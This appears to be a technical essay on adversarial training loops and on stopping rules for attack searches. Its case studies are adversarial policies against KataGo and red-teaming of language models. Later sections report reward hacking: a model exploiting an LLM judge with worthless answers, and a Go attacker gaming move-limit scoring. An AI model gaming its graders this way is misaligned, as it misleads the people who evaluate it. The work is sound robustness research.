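In large games, developers usually stop PSRO long before the point where neither side can gain. Until that point, even the exact double oracle algorithm doesn't guarantee that the defender improves with every round. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives a small counterexample in which both sides choose from the same three policies. The second beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and all other pairings are draws.

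If both lists start with only the first policy, each side can lose at most 1. The second policy is the best response to the first, so both sides add it to their lists. Because it beats the first, the restricted equilibrium is to always play the second policy. But the third policy, which is not yet on either list, beats the second by 2. The worst-case loss has doubled, so a developer who stopped here would have done better to stop a round earlier.

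The fault lies in choosing the mixture from the restricted game, which includes only opponents already on the list. McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle algorithm instead chooses the mixture of listed policies with the smallest worst-case loss against all opponents in the full game. In the example, it plays the first policy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Against this mixture, the second policy gains ⅔ × 1 and the third gains ⅓ × 2, so the worst-case loss is ⅔.

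| Policies on each list | Double oracle: mixture and worst-case loss | Anytime version: mixture and worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | First only, 1 | First only, 1 |
| First and second | Second only, 2 | ⅔ first and ⅓ second, ⅔ |
| All three | Third only, 0 | Third only, 0 |

With the anytime version, the worst-case loss can never rise. Write D_t for the defender's list in round t. The algorithm achieves

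E_t = min over mixtures q of D_t [ max over α in Π of J(α, q) ].

The next list contains everything in D_t and perhaps one more policy. Adding a policy can't raise the minimum, so E_{t+1} ≤ E_t, and the developer can stop after any round with E no higher than it was in earlier rounds.

The algorithm has to choose a new best response whenever one exists. In the second round of the example, the second and third policies are equally good responses to the mixture. If the algorithm picked the second, which is already on the list, nothing would change and it would be stuck at a loss of ⅔. McAleer and colleagues warn that preferring new responses may be hard when the responses are learned. A developer who stopped because the lists had stopped growing would then stop too early, but measuring the gap would show that it isn't 0.

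Computing the safest mixture exactly requires considering every possible opponent, which is impossible in large games. Anytime PSRO approximates this mixture by continuously training one opponent while shifting the mixture's weights towards the policies that do better against it. If that opponent were always an exact best response, the two sides' combined exploitability could rise only by a small amount that depends on the accuracy of the weights. This isn't guaranteed with a learned opponent, because weaknesses it hasn't found don't affect the weights.

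Anytime PSRO's results are still encouraging. In a game where players choose points on a two-dimensional landscape, it rarely became more exploitable from one round to the next and was less exploitable than ordinary PSRO throughout. Ordinary PSRO took about five million episodes just to get back to the exploitability of its random starting policy. However, McAleer and colleagues estimated exploitability in this game and in Goofspiel by training new opponents from scratch, so the true values could be higher.

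### Judging the list by its best mixture

In the second round of the three-policy game, the two algorithms have the same lists but very different worst-case losses. A score can therefore get worse although the list has improved. It can also improve when the list hasn't changed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, fictitious play's worst-case loss falls from 1.5 to about 1.37 between two rounds because the weights shift, without any new policy. Someone watching only the score would conclude that the search was still finding new policies.

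Wang and colleagues recommend judging a list of policies by the exploitability of its best mixture. Adding policies never increases this value, and it reaches 0 exactly when some mixture of the listed policies is an equilibrium. Finding the best mixture takes a lot of computation because comparing mixtures requires many best-response calculations.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) applies the same idea to the choice of new policies. The method generates several candidates, estimates how exploitable the whole population would be after adding each one, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, rather than adding the best response to the current mixture. The candidates share one neural network to limit the computation. Across several games, the method reached lower exploitability in far fewer rounds than earlier versions of PSRO.

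In the three-policy game, when the lists contain only the first policy, the usual rule adds the second because it beats the first by 1. Adding the third would immediately reduce the worst-case loss to 0, but the third only draws with the first, so training that rewards beating the current opponent doesn't favor it. Selection by population exploitability would choose the third policy, but only if it had already been generated as a candidate. An estimate of exploitability that omits some attack will be too low. The method should help a developer reach a good population sooner, but it doesn't show that the population is complete.

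Adding only deterministic policies can also cause delay. In larger versions of rock-paper-scissors where the only equilibrium plays every move equally often, an algorithm that adds one deterministic policy at a time must eventually add one for every move. Self-Play PSRO, by McAleer and colleagues, also adds a randomised policy each round, which it gets by training against the opponent's current best response and averaging the policy over the course of training. It needed only a few rounds in many of the games they tried. A developer therefore can't assume that a population has covered more of the game just because it took more rounds to build.

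### Alternating without a stored population

The simplest outer loop keeps no list, so each side trains only against the other's latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes the policies cycle. If the defender starts with rock, the attacker learns paper, and the defender then learns scissors. The next attacker learns rock, and the defender learns paper. The third attacker learns scissors, and the defender returns to rock.

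The defender's worst-case loss stays at 1 throughout, even though the defender ends every round by beating the latest attacker. According to Wang and colleagues, iterated best responses cycle or otherwise fail to converge in many games.

The defender in this loop also forgets how to beat earlier attacks. After the third round it plays rock again and loses every game to paper, which it had learned to beat in the first round. Testing each new defender against all the old attackers would reveal the cycle at this point. It wouldn't reveal a weakness that no attacker has found yet, such as the one in the simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained.

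Taking smaller steps doesn't stop the cycling if both sides take them at the same rate. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) compared four schemes on rock-paper-scissors in which both sides updated at the same rate. In two of them, each side jumped to its best response, and in the other two, each side took a small step in the direction that improved its score. One scheme of each kind updated the two sides in turn, and the other updated them simultaneously. None reached low exploitability.

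### When alternation loses control of the system

In a control task, alternation can do more harm than the wasted effort of cycling. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), analysed a popular scheme that trains a controller and a disturbance in turn. They used linear-quadratic systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and both sides' actions, and costs depend on the squares of the states and actions. These are among the few continuous control problems with exact solutions.

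In their one-dimensional example, the state x is a single number that the defender tries to keep near 0. The defender's action is −Kx and the attacker's is −Lx, so training amounts to adjusting the numbers K and L. After each step, x becomes m · x, where

m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

The state shrinks towards 0 if m is between −1 and 1, and otherwise it does not settle. The damage at each step is

x² + (Kx)² − 2.0736(Lx)².

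The last term charges the attacker for its effort, so that pushing harder isn't automatically better.

Suppose the defender starts at K = −4.6. Without an attacker, m is 0.63 and the system is stable. When the attacker trains against this defender, L keeps rising. Once L reaches about 2.47, m reaches 1 and the state stops shrinking. Zhang and colleagues show that the attacker's problem has no solution in this case, so the inner loop has no worst attack to converge on. This defender was therefore a bad starting point, even though it looked sound before the first round.

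Alternating can fail even from a better starting point. At K = −6.6, the attacker has a best response, L = −2.56, and the system is stable, with m at about −0.65. The attacker is then frozen while the defender trains. The defender's own part of the damage is (1 + K²)x² per step, and the penalty for the attacker's effort, about 13.6x², is subtracted from it. Once K rises above about −3.55, the total is negative, and the defender gains by making x larger. Its training therefore pushes K towards −2.92, where m reaches 1 and the measured damage falls without limit as the system becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that even extremely small steps lead there if the defender takes enough of them.

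The defender's score improves throughout training because the frozen attacker keeps incurring a penalty for a disturbance that no sensible attacker would continue. Training the defender until it stops improving is therefore the wrong rule in this case.

Their remedy is to let the defender take only one small step before the attacker trains again to its best response. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N after N defender steps. The defender must start from a controller that already limits the damage from the worst disturbance, and its steps must be small enough. For the bad start at K = −4.6, even alternating single steps between the two sides worked once they had adjusted the controller to amplify disturbances less. The proof covers only linear systems and assumes exact gradients. Most practical control problems are harder than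 this one, so it would be unwise to expect alternation to behave better there.

### A fast attacker and a slow defender

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a much broader class of games. Under their principle of timescale separation, the attacker should learn much faster than the defender. In one version, the attacker computes an exact best response before every small defender step. In the other, both sides take gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger.

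Rock-paper-scissors shows why this works. Suppose a defender plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. The attacker's best response is paper, which wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, for a damage of 0.1. If the defender then switched fully to its own best response, it would play only scissors, and its worst-case damage would rise from 0.1 to 1. Moving two percentage points from rock to scissors instead lowers the worst-case damage to 0.06. The next attacker responds to the new defender, so the defender never overcommits against an old attacker. Of the schemes compared on this game, only the one with an exact attacker got close to zero exploitability.

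By the theorem, the defender's worst-case damage, averaged over all rounds, comes within ε of the best possible after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. That number can still be very large. With exact attackers, it grows as 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies it by 4. For the version with two step sizes, the bound in the proof grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024.

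The assumptions are also demanding:

- Both policies are tables with a separate probability for every action in every state. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks.
- A quantity called the mismatch coefficient must be finite. It compares how often best-response play visits each state with how often episodes start there.
- The guarantee is for the average over the run. The defender to deploy is one drawn at random from all the rounds, and the last one may be worse. Liu and colleagues say that known techniques would extend the result to the final defender.

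The condition on the mismatch coefficient matters most for finding rare attacks. If best-response play reaches a state in which no episode ever starts, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This happens in any game that always begins from the same position, including chess and the invented example with two routes. The condition in effect requires that episodes sometimes start partway along the eight-action sequence, where the attacker could find the rest by chance. A developer who can choose the starting states can meet this requirement, but only by spreading them widely enough to include states that nobody has thought of as dangerous.

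Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem is a poor stopping rule because the number of rounds it requires depends on a coefficient that is unknown for most games. It is useful in practice as advice on how to train. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough to compute an exact attacker, Liu and colleagues found that training with an exact attacker gave the lowest exploitability, and that training with a large enough difference in learning rates did nearly as well.

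Liu and colleagues also tried the method on simulated sumo robots, where exact best responses can't be computed. With equal learning rates, the defender's score swung up and down during training, but when the attacker learned faster than the defender, the score settled quickly. They then trained new attackers against the finished defenders. These attackers did worse against the slower-learning defender than against defenders trained with self-play, fictitious play or equal learning rates. A settled score was therefore a better sign of a robust defender here than it would have been under plain alternation.

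## Nine rounds of attack and defence in the game of Go

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go, but the rules determine the winner, so an attacker can't succeed by fooling a judge. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports nine rounds of the outer loop on KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program. It also gives the reason for stopping each attacker's training, which few papers do.

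### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The experiment began with an attacker from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The first attacker trained for that paper tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took only 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day here is one day's work by an Nvidia V100 processor). After KataGo was given a rule that stopped it from passing too soon, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games.

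A second search against the patched program found a completely different attack. The first attack had worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all, but the second also worked when KataGo played far above human strength. The second attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train. A developer who had stopped after fixing the first weakness would have missed the more serious one.

In this second attack, called the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects its mistake only one move before it loses the ring. An amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. The attacker itself loses to amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by being good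 at Go.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He is more than 70% confident that the network learned a simple way of counting the empty points around a group by passing information between neighbouring stones. This method would work in over 99.9% of positions, so ordinary training would do little to replace it with a better one.

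### Search visits and the curriculum

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search is a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches before it plays. At 1 visit it relies on the network alone. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network is stronger than any human at 64 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and the original cyclic attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

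An attacker's win rate therefore means little without the defender's visit count. The researchers also use the visit count to adjust the difficulty of training. A new attacker would lose almost every game to a defender at full strength and learn little, so they usually start the defender at a few visits and double the number when the attacker wins more than 75% of its games. At high counts, typically 512 and above, they require 90% instead, because games against a defender with more visits take much more compute to generate and keeping the attacker at the easier level for longer uses less.

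In this curriculum, the threshold decides when the attacker moves to a stronger defender, not when its training ends. Errors in the measured win rate can still do harm. In a later run, unrepresentative samples of games caused an attacker to move too early to a defender using 1,024 visits, and the researchers had to return it to one using 256.

The attackers' network has about 1 million parameters, compared with the defender's 47 million. In tests, the attackers use 600 visits per move, and their search queries the defender's network to predict the defender's replies. The threat model lets an attacker query that network but not read its parameters.

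### How each side's training ended

Defender 0 was KataGo's June 2022 network, and attacker 0 was the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the researchers first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. They then froze the defender and trained the next attacker, starting from the previous one.

They stopped training the defender when its win rate levelled off, which usually happened quickly. In round 1 it levelled off after 14 GPU-days, but they continued to 61 in the hope of a perfect score, which they didn't get. They chose a checkpoint with a high win rate, preferring one whose neighbours also did well, which made it less likely that the high win rate was luck.

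Even so, one measurement can plateau while another is still improving. Throughout round 9, the defender won about 97% of its training games, which were played at 300 visits, but its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%.

For the attackers, Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no consistent stopping criterion. They generally aimed for a high win rate at a particular number of visits or kept to a rough budget of training steps. The reasons changed as the rounds became harder:

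| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most defender visits in attack training | Why attack training ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | High visits made new games slow to generate |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Same as round 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Reached 75% at 256 visits, at a similar cost to earlier rounds |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Progress too slow to reach the same target |
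| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Progress slow, and higher visits seemed out of reach within the budget |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Budget of around 250 million steps |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Planned for 200 million steps, extended to 372 million |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Budget of around 250 million steps |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Longer final run, to test the last defender |

In total, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days of compute and the defenders used 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The compute needed for the attackers therefore limited the number of rounds. It also led the researchers to accept weaker attackers from round 6 onwards, although they were unsure whether a defender learns much from a weak attacker.

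The training curriculum caused part of the trouble in round 4. The researchers first trained the attacker against a half-trained version of the defender, then moved it to the finished defender at 64 visits, where it won only 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. More practice against the half-trained version barely helped, but starting with the finished defender at 4 visits worked. Tseng and colleagues suspect that they would have needed 420 fewer GPU-days if they had done this from the beginning. During this round they also changed a setting so that the defender chose its moves more carefully in training, so attackers from then on probably faced stronger play than the first three had.

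Round 7 almost ended too soon. At 190 million steps, 10 million before the planned stop, the attacker's win rate began to rise noticeably faster, so the researchers let the run continue for another 182 million steps. If the improvement had begun at 210 million steps, they would probably have missed it and recorded another weak attacker. Attackers 6 and 8 stopped at 228 and 230 million steps, and nobody knows how well they would have done with more training.

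### The weak attackers and the strong one

Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did especially badly once their defenders had 16 or more visits. Each of these three defenders would have looked robust if tested only against the attacker from its own round. A developer who ended the outer loop when attacks stopped working might well have stopped at round 5 or 6.

The ninth attacker showed that this would have been a mistake. It won 59% of its games against defender 9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Even at 4,096 visits, it also beat every earlier defender, including the three that had looked robust. Tseng and colleagues put defender 9's rating at 4,096 visits at about 5,017, on a scale where the highest human rating was then 3,877.

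Unlike defenders in plain alternation, these defenders had not forgotten the older attacks. Defender 9 reliably beat attackers 1 to 8, probably because its training data still contained games from every earlier round. But all nine attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defenders learned to handle each variation but did not learn to handle the cyclic attack in general.

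Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against defender 9 without using any of the defenders from rounds 1 to 8. One started from an early version of the original attacker, from before it had discovered the cyclic attack. It still learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its progress then levelled off, and at 4,096 visits it won only 4%. The other started from the finished original attacker and did similarly, winning 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

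Both runs reached a plateau, but neither plateau was the worst case. At 4,096 visits, attacker 9 won 59% of games against the same defender under the same threat model, so the first attacker was at least 55 percentage points below the worst case. Its training curve did not show this. Without attacker 9, two independent runs that levelled off at about 5% would have looked like good evidence that defender 9 was safe at high visits.

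These two attackers did not need their own 600 visits to win at 512 visits. They still won more than half of their games when the researchers cut them to 64 visits, and they won some games even with no search.

### Harder defenders or stuck attackers

The weak rounds may have occurred because defenders 5, 6 and 8 were harder to attack, or because their attackers got stuck in local optima, which are policies that no small change improves. Tseng and colleagues favour the second explanation but don't claim to have settled the question.

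The main evidence that some defenders were harder to attack than others is how quickly the attackers trained. Attacker 9's win rate rose faster than those of attackers 5, 6 and 8. Attacker 9's success against all the defenders shows that a strong attack exists against each of them, but not that these attacks were equally easy to find. Defender 5 might have had as many weaknesses as defender 9 and still have required a longer search.

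The evidence that attackers got stuck is more varied. Attacker 9 began as a copy of attacker 8, one of the weak ones, so attacker 8 was clearly not at the limit of what this training method could achieve. Attacker 9 first settled on a consistent shape for the inner group, built around *kos* (positions where the players could recapture single stones from each other repeatedly), which attackers 7 and 8 had also used. Later in its run, it abandoned kos for a small diamond shape. Someone watching only its style of play could have concluded, well before the end, that it had converged.

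The separately trained attackers also suggest that the starting point matters. The one that levelled off at 4% still visibly resembled the early version it had started from, even though a better attack was available. In another run, the researchers started an attacker from a copy of KataGo itself, which already played Go superbly. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps. Other attackers had clearly improved by then, though this one might have improved later.

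Short training may explain why attackers 6 and 8 were weak, since each had only about 300 GPU-days, but attacker 5 had 862 and was still weak. Some of attacker 9's advantage may have come from a change in the training settings. In round 9 the researchers noticed that higher win rates in training were not producing a stronger attacker in tests, so they changed the settings to match the tests more closely.

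On balance, stuck or undertrained attackers are a more likely explanation than unusually robust defenders, especially since attacker 9 was developed from attacker 8. Training several new attackers against defenders 5, 6 and 8 with round 9's budget and settings would test this better. If most of them succeeded quickly, the original attackers were probably stuck. If they all took much longer than attacker 9 had, the defenders were probably harder to attack.

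The original cyclic attacker shows that slow early progress is a poor guide to a run's final result. It made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against high visit counts. The team had considered cancelling the run but let it continue because it had idle GPUs. A budget like those of rounds 6 and 8 could easily have ended the run before it found this strategy.

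For the same reason, Tseng and colleagues decline to predict what more training would have done for the attacker that levelled off at 4%. Its curve is consistent with either a permanent plateau or a pause before a jump. They also found no reliable way to train attacks that keep working at high visits. Starting from an attacker that already beat a strong defender often seemed to help, as did a gradual curriculum, but both had exceptions.

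### KataGo's own rounds

Meanwhile, Wu was running a slower outer loop on KataGo. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games began from positions with a cyclic attack already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After the researchers trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

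Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against the December 2023 network. One new attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a cyclic attack. They started another from the early version of the original attacker to encourage exploration, and it instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating board positions then prevented KataGo from taking stones back in time. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked much less well at higher visit counts. The weakness had probably existed for some time, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged such positions.

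Partway through training for the gift attack, the attacker learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the training system picked a winner from the unfinished board. The researchers worried that the attacker would learn to appear to be winning at the cut-off in games it would eventually have lost. They began counting these drawn-out games as losses, which reduced their share of games from 59% to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than any ordinary loss, which eliminated them.

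In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of its 200 games at 512 visits. But another 293 GPU-days of training, starting from the May 2023 attacker, produced a cyclic attacker that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped because games at high visits were taking too much compute. The 56% is therefore a lower bound, and more training would probably have raised it.

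This newest attacker also beat the older December 2023 network more often than the attacker trained specifically against that network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The specialist had received nearly four times as much additional training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the specialist's long curriculum had slowed it down and that it had happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve by small changes.

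Wu took a similar view of the attackers in general. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its results, Wu pointed out that there are an enormous number of different cyclic positions. Ordinary training games rarely contain them, so KataGo handles many of them badly. An attacker will probably find one or two of these flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then have little reason to look for the others. If this is right, each round of the outer loop removes only a small part of the problem, and the number of rounds completed is a poor guide to how much remains.

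### Robustness as the cost of an attack

It may be impossible to make a Go program that never loses to a trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a definition of robustness based on the cost of an attack. For a defender δ and a required win rate of 1 − p, it is

C_p(δ) = the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share 1 − p of games against δ.

The attacker may use no more computation per move than the defender, and the minimum is over all training methods under consideration. Dividing C_p(δ) by the computation used to train δ gives a relative version for comparing large and small systems.

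Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this quantity, because the method that needs the fewest resources can't need more than one that worked. A 50% win rate has an upper bound even without an attack, because a second copy of the defender, trained in the same way, would win half its games against the first. An attacker that could read the defender's parameters could copy them without any training.

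These are the attackers' total training costs, including the earlier attackers they were built on, as a share of the defenders':

| Defender | Attacker's cost, relative to the defender's | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% |
| Defender 9 | 26% | 59% |

Defender 9 seems to take the most compute to attack, and the nine rounds probably helped. But the 26% includes the original attacker and all nine rounds of attack training, some of which was wasted. Someone who already had attacker 8 would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the compute used for the defender. The share for the May 2024 network also fell partly because KataGo itself had used more compute by then.

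The definition suits developers who expect attackers with limited resources, but they still have to decide when to stop searching. They would like to say that a successful attack takes at least a certain amount of compute, and a failed search cannot establish that. The attacker that levelled off at 4% took about 5% as much compute to train as defender 9. This shows that one method failed with that much compute, but a different starting point or curriculum might have succeeded with less.

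### KataGo since 2024

Some researchers have tried to fix the weakness by changing the network's design. KataGo's convolutional networks build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which seemed a plausible cause of their trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to play at the level of top humans. After 409 GPU-days of additional training, a cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe that hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

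The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024 and added support for transformers in 2026. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks, which would have required reworking their code, so their win rates apply to the older ones. Neither greater strength nor a new design is a good reason to assume that the weakness is gone.

In the most prominent recent result from ordinary play, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The match shows roughly how large a head start the best human needs when playing normally. By contrast, a Go expert on the team that discovered the cyclic attack learned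 it from the attacker's games and beat a KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone handicap. That was an earlier version of KataGo, but the comparison shows that a program can be far weaker in its worst case than in ordinary play.

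## How a search gets stuck on a weaker attack

An attacker can settle on a weak attack even with a frozen defender, a reliable score and plenty of compute, as several of the Go attackers did. Many learned attackers use policy-gradient methods, and the formula behind those methods shows how this happens.

### What a policy gradient reinforces

A policy-gradient method adjusts the attacker's parameters in the direction that increases expected damage fastest. In the simplest case, the attacker has a separate number θ(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and raising that number makes the action more likely:

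α(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for this case. For episodes that end, it amounts to

∂J / ∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · α(a | s) · A(s, a).

Here d(s) is the average number of times per episode that the attacker reaches state s, and α(a | s) is how often it then picks action a. The last factor, the advantage A(s, a), is the damage the attacker can expect after picking a, minus the damage it can expect from s on average.

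Because the factors multiply, a state the attacker never reaches contributes nothing to the gradient, however much damage the attacker could do there. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a policy that never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, even if it is far from the best policy. In practice, the attacker estimates the gradient from the episodes it plays, so an attack it has never sampled cannot affect the update.

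Rarely visiting a state is nearly as bad as never visiting it. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a long chain of states in which only one of four actions moves forward and the only reward is at the far end. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain, and so are many of the higher derivatives. The search would therefore look like it had reached a plateau even if the gradient were calculated exactly.

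### The two routes again

In the invented example, one opening action leads to 0.3 damage, and another begins an eight-action sequence that does 1.0. An attacker that picks all four actions equally often does about 0.075 damage on average. The action that leads to 0.3 damage has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.075 = 0.225, so its gradient is 0.25 × 0.225 ≈ 0.056.

The long route's opening has a value of 1/16,384 ≈ 0.00006 at this stage, because the attacker would have to guess seven more actions correctly. Its advantage is about −0.075 and its gradient about −0.019, almost the same as for the two openings that never do damage. Following the exact gradient therefore makes the long route's opening less likely, even though it is the best one.

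Practice on the seven later actions doesn't make up for this, because the gradient towards the right choice for each one is about 0.00001, roughly five thousand times smaller than the gradient towards the short route.

Suppose that learning puts 97% on the short route's opening and 1% on each of the others. The attacker's choices further along the long route are still close to random, so its chance of completing that route falls from 1 in 65,536 to

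0.01 × (1/4)^7 = 1 in 1,638,400.

Playing at random, the attacker would need about 45,000 episodes for an even chance of completing the long route once. Now that it has nearly mastered the short route, it would need about 1.1 million. Its average damage is 0.291, and perfecting the short route can add only another 0.009, so the reward curve looks converged.

The attacker is now close to a local optimum. The long route's opening has a positive advantage only if it leads to more than 0.291 damage on average, which requires the attacker to get each of the seven remaining actions right about 84% of the time. Until the attacker reaches that accuracy, every update that works as intended moves it further from the best attack.

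The formula also helps to separate four causes of getting stuck, which often occur together:

- **Sparse reward:** the attacker almost never reaches a state where it can do damage, so d(s) is tiny wherever it matters. The pole-balancing attackers that never ended an episode had this problem.
- **Early commitment:** a partial success raises the average, which gives every attack that is still worse a negative advantage.
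- **Dependence on the starting policy:** α(a | s) at the start of training determines which attacks the attacker samples often enough to reinforce.
- **Loss of variety:** as training concentrates on successful attacks, α(a | s) shrinks for the alternatives, including some that could have become better.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Policy gradients provably reach the best policy under some conditions. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a policy stored as a table, with exact gradients and small enough steps, provided that an episode can start in any state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, under the same condition on starting states, the remaining shortfall after t updates is at most proportional to 1/t.

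Few attackers satisfy these assumptions. A game of Go starts from an empty board, the attacker's parameters belong to a neural network, and the gradient comes from a limited number of episodes. As in the theorem on fast attackers and slow defenders, the result depends heavily on the condition on starting states. A random attacker that started one action before the end of the long route would succeed a quarter of the time, and it could then learn the earlier actions one at a time, working backwards.

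Convergence can take impractically long even when the assumptions hold. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that the number of updates can grow as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in how many steps ahead rewards matter. This can happen even with exact gradients, a reasonable starting policy and well-spread starting states. The 1/t rate is consistent with this result because it omits a problem-dependent constant that can be enormous.

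Agarwal and colleagues show that a variant called the natural policy gradient converges much faster. It cancels the factor d(s), so the policy changes as quickly in a rarely visited state as in a common one. With exact advantages, this method would improve the late steps of the long route even if the attacker rarely reached them. But an attacker that learns from its own episodes can't measure advantages in states it doesn't reach.

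Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to explore can solve the chain of states with a manageable number of samples. However, those algorithms work with small tables of states, and a Go game or a conversation has too many states to list.

### Which weakness an attacker finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how much the starting policy matters. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems. The only reward was the verdict of another language model, which judged each answer. Language-model judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. The trained model is in effect an attacker, and the judge is a frozen defender.

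On its own, the attacker produced the 14 kinds of tricks studied in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. In three control runs, it never learned to exploit the most vulnerable judge within 300 training steps. That judge would have accepted some of the tricks on most problems, but the attacker produced them too rarely to learn this.

The researchers then taught the model to produce each trick at a chosen low rate before training began. They predicted that it would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure:

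exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × share of those the judge accepts

This held in all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. The model never exploited low-exposure tricks, and the higher a trick's exposure, the sooner the model began to exploit it.

In four other runs, the model started with two tricks, and the one the judge accepted less often was several times more common. The more common trick took over first in all four. By step 300 the better trick had replaced it in three runs, but in the fourth the model had stopped producing the better trick. As in the two-route example, that run stayed with the weaker trick, which the judge accepted on 61% of test problems, although the other would have worked on 90%.

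These results come from one small model, and the researchers had planted the tricks themselves. Still, the results fit the gradient formula closely and suggest that, early in a search, how often the attacker tries an attack may matter more than how damaging it is.

### Attackers that narrow as they succeed

Two studies from November 2026 track the loss of variety in attackers trained against language models. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker was a model with 14 billion parameters and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each of 96 harmful requests, the attacker wrote 16 prompts meant to get the defender to comply. A third model judged whether each prompt had worked. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and training reinforced the prompts that did better than the average for their request. The defender trained once after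 every two attacker updates, and each of the three runs lasted 24 attacker updates.

To measure variety, Tava used a model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the prompts that the attacker writes for request b after u updates. The share of variety retained is then

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0),

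where ADR stands for attack diversity retention. A value of 1 means as much variety as the untrained attacker had.

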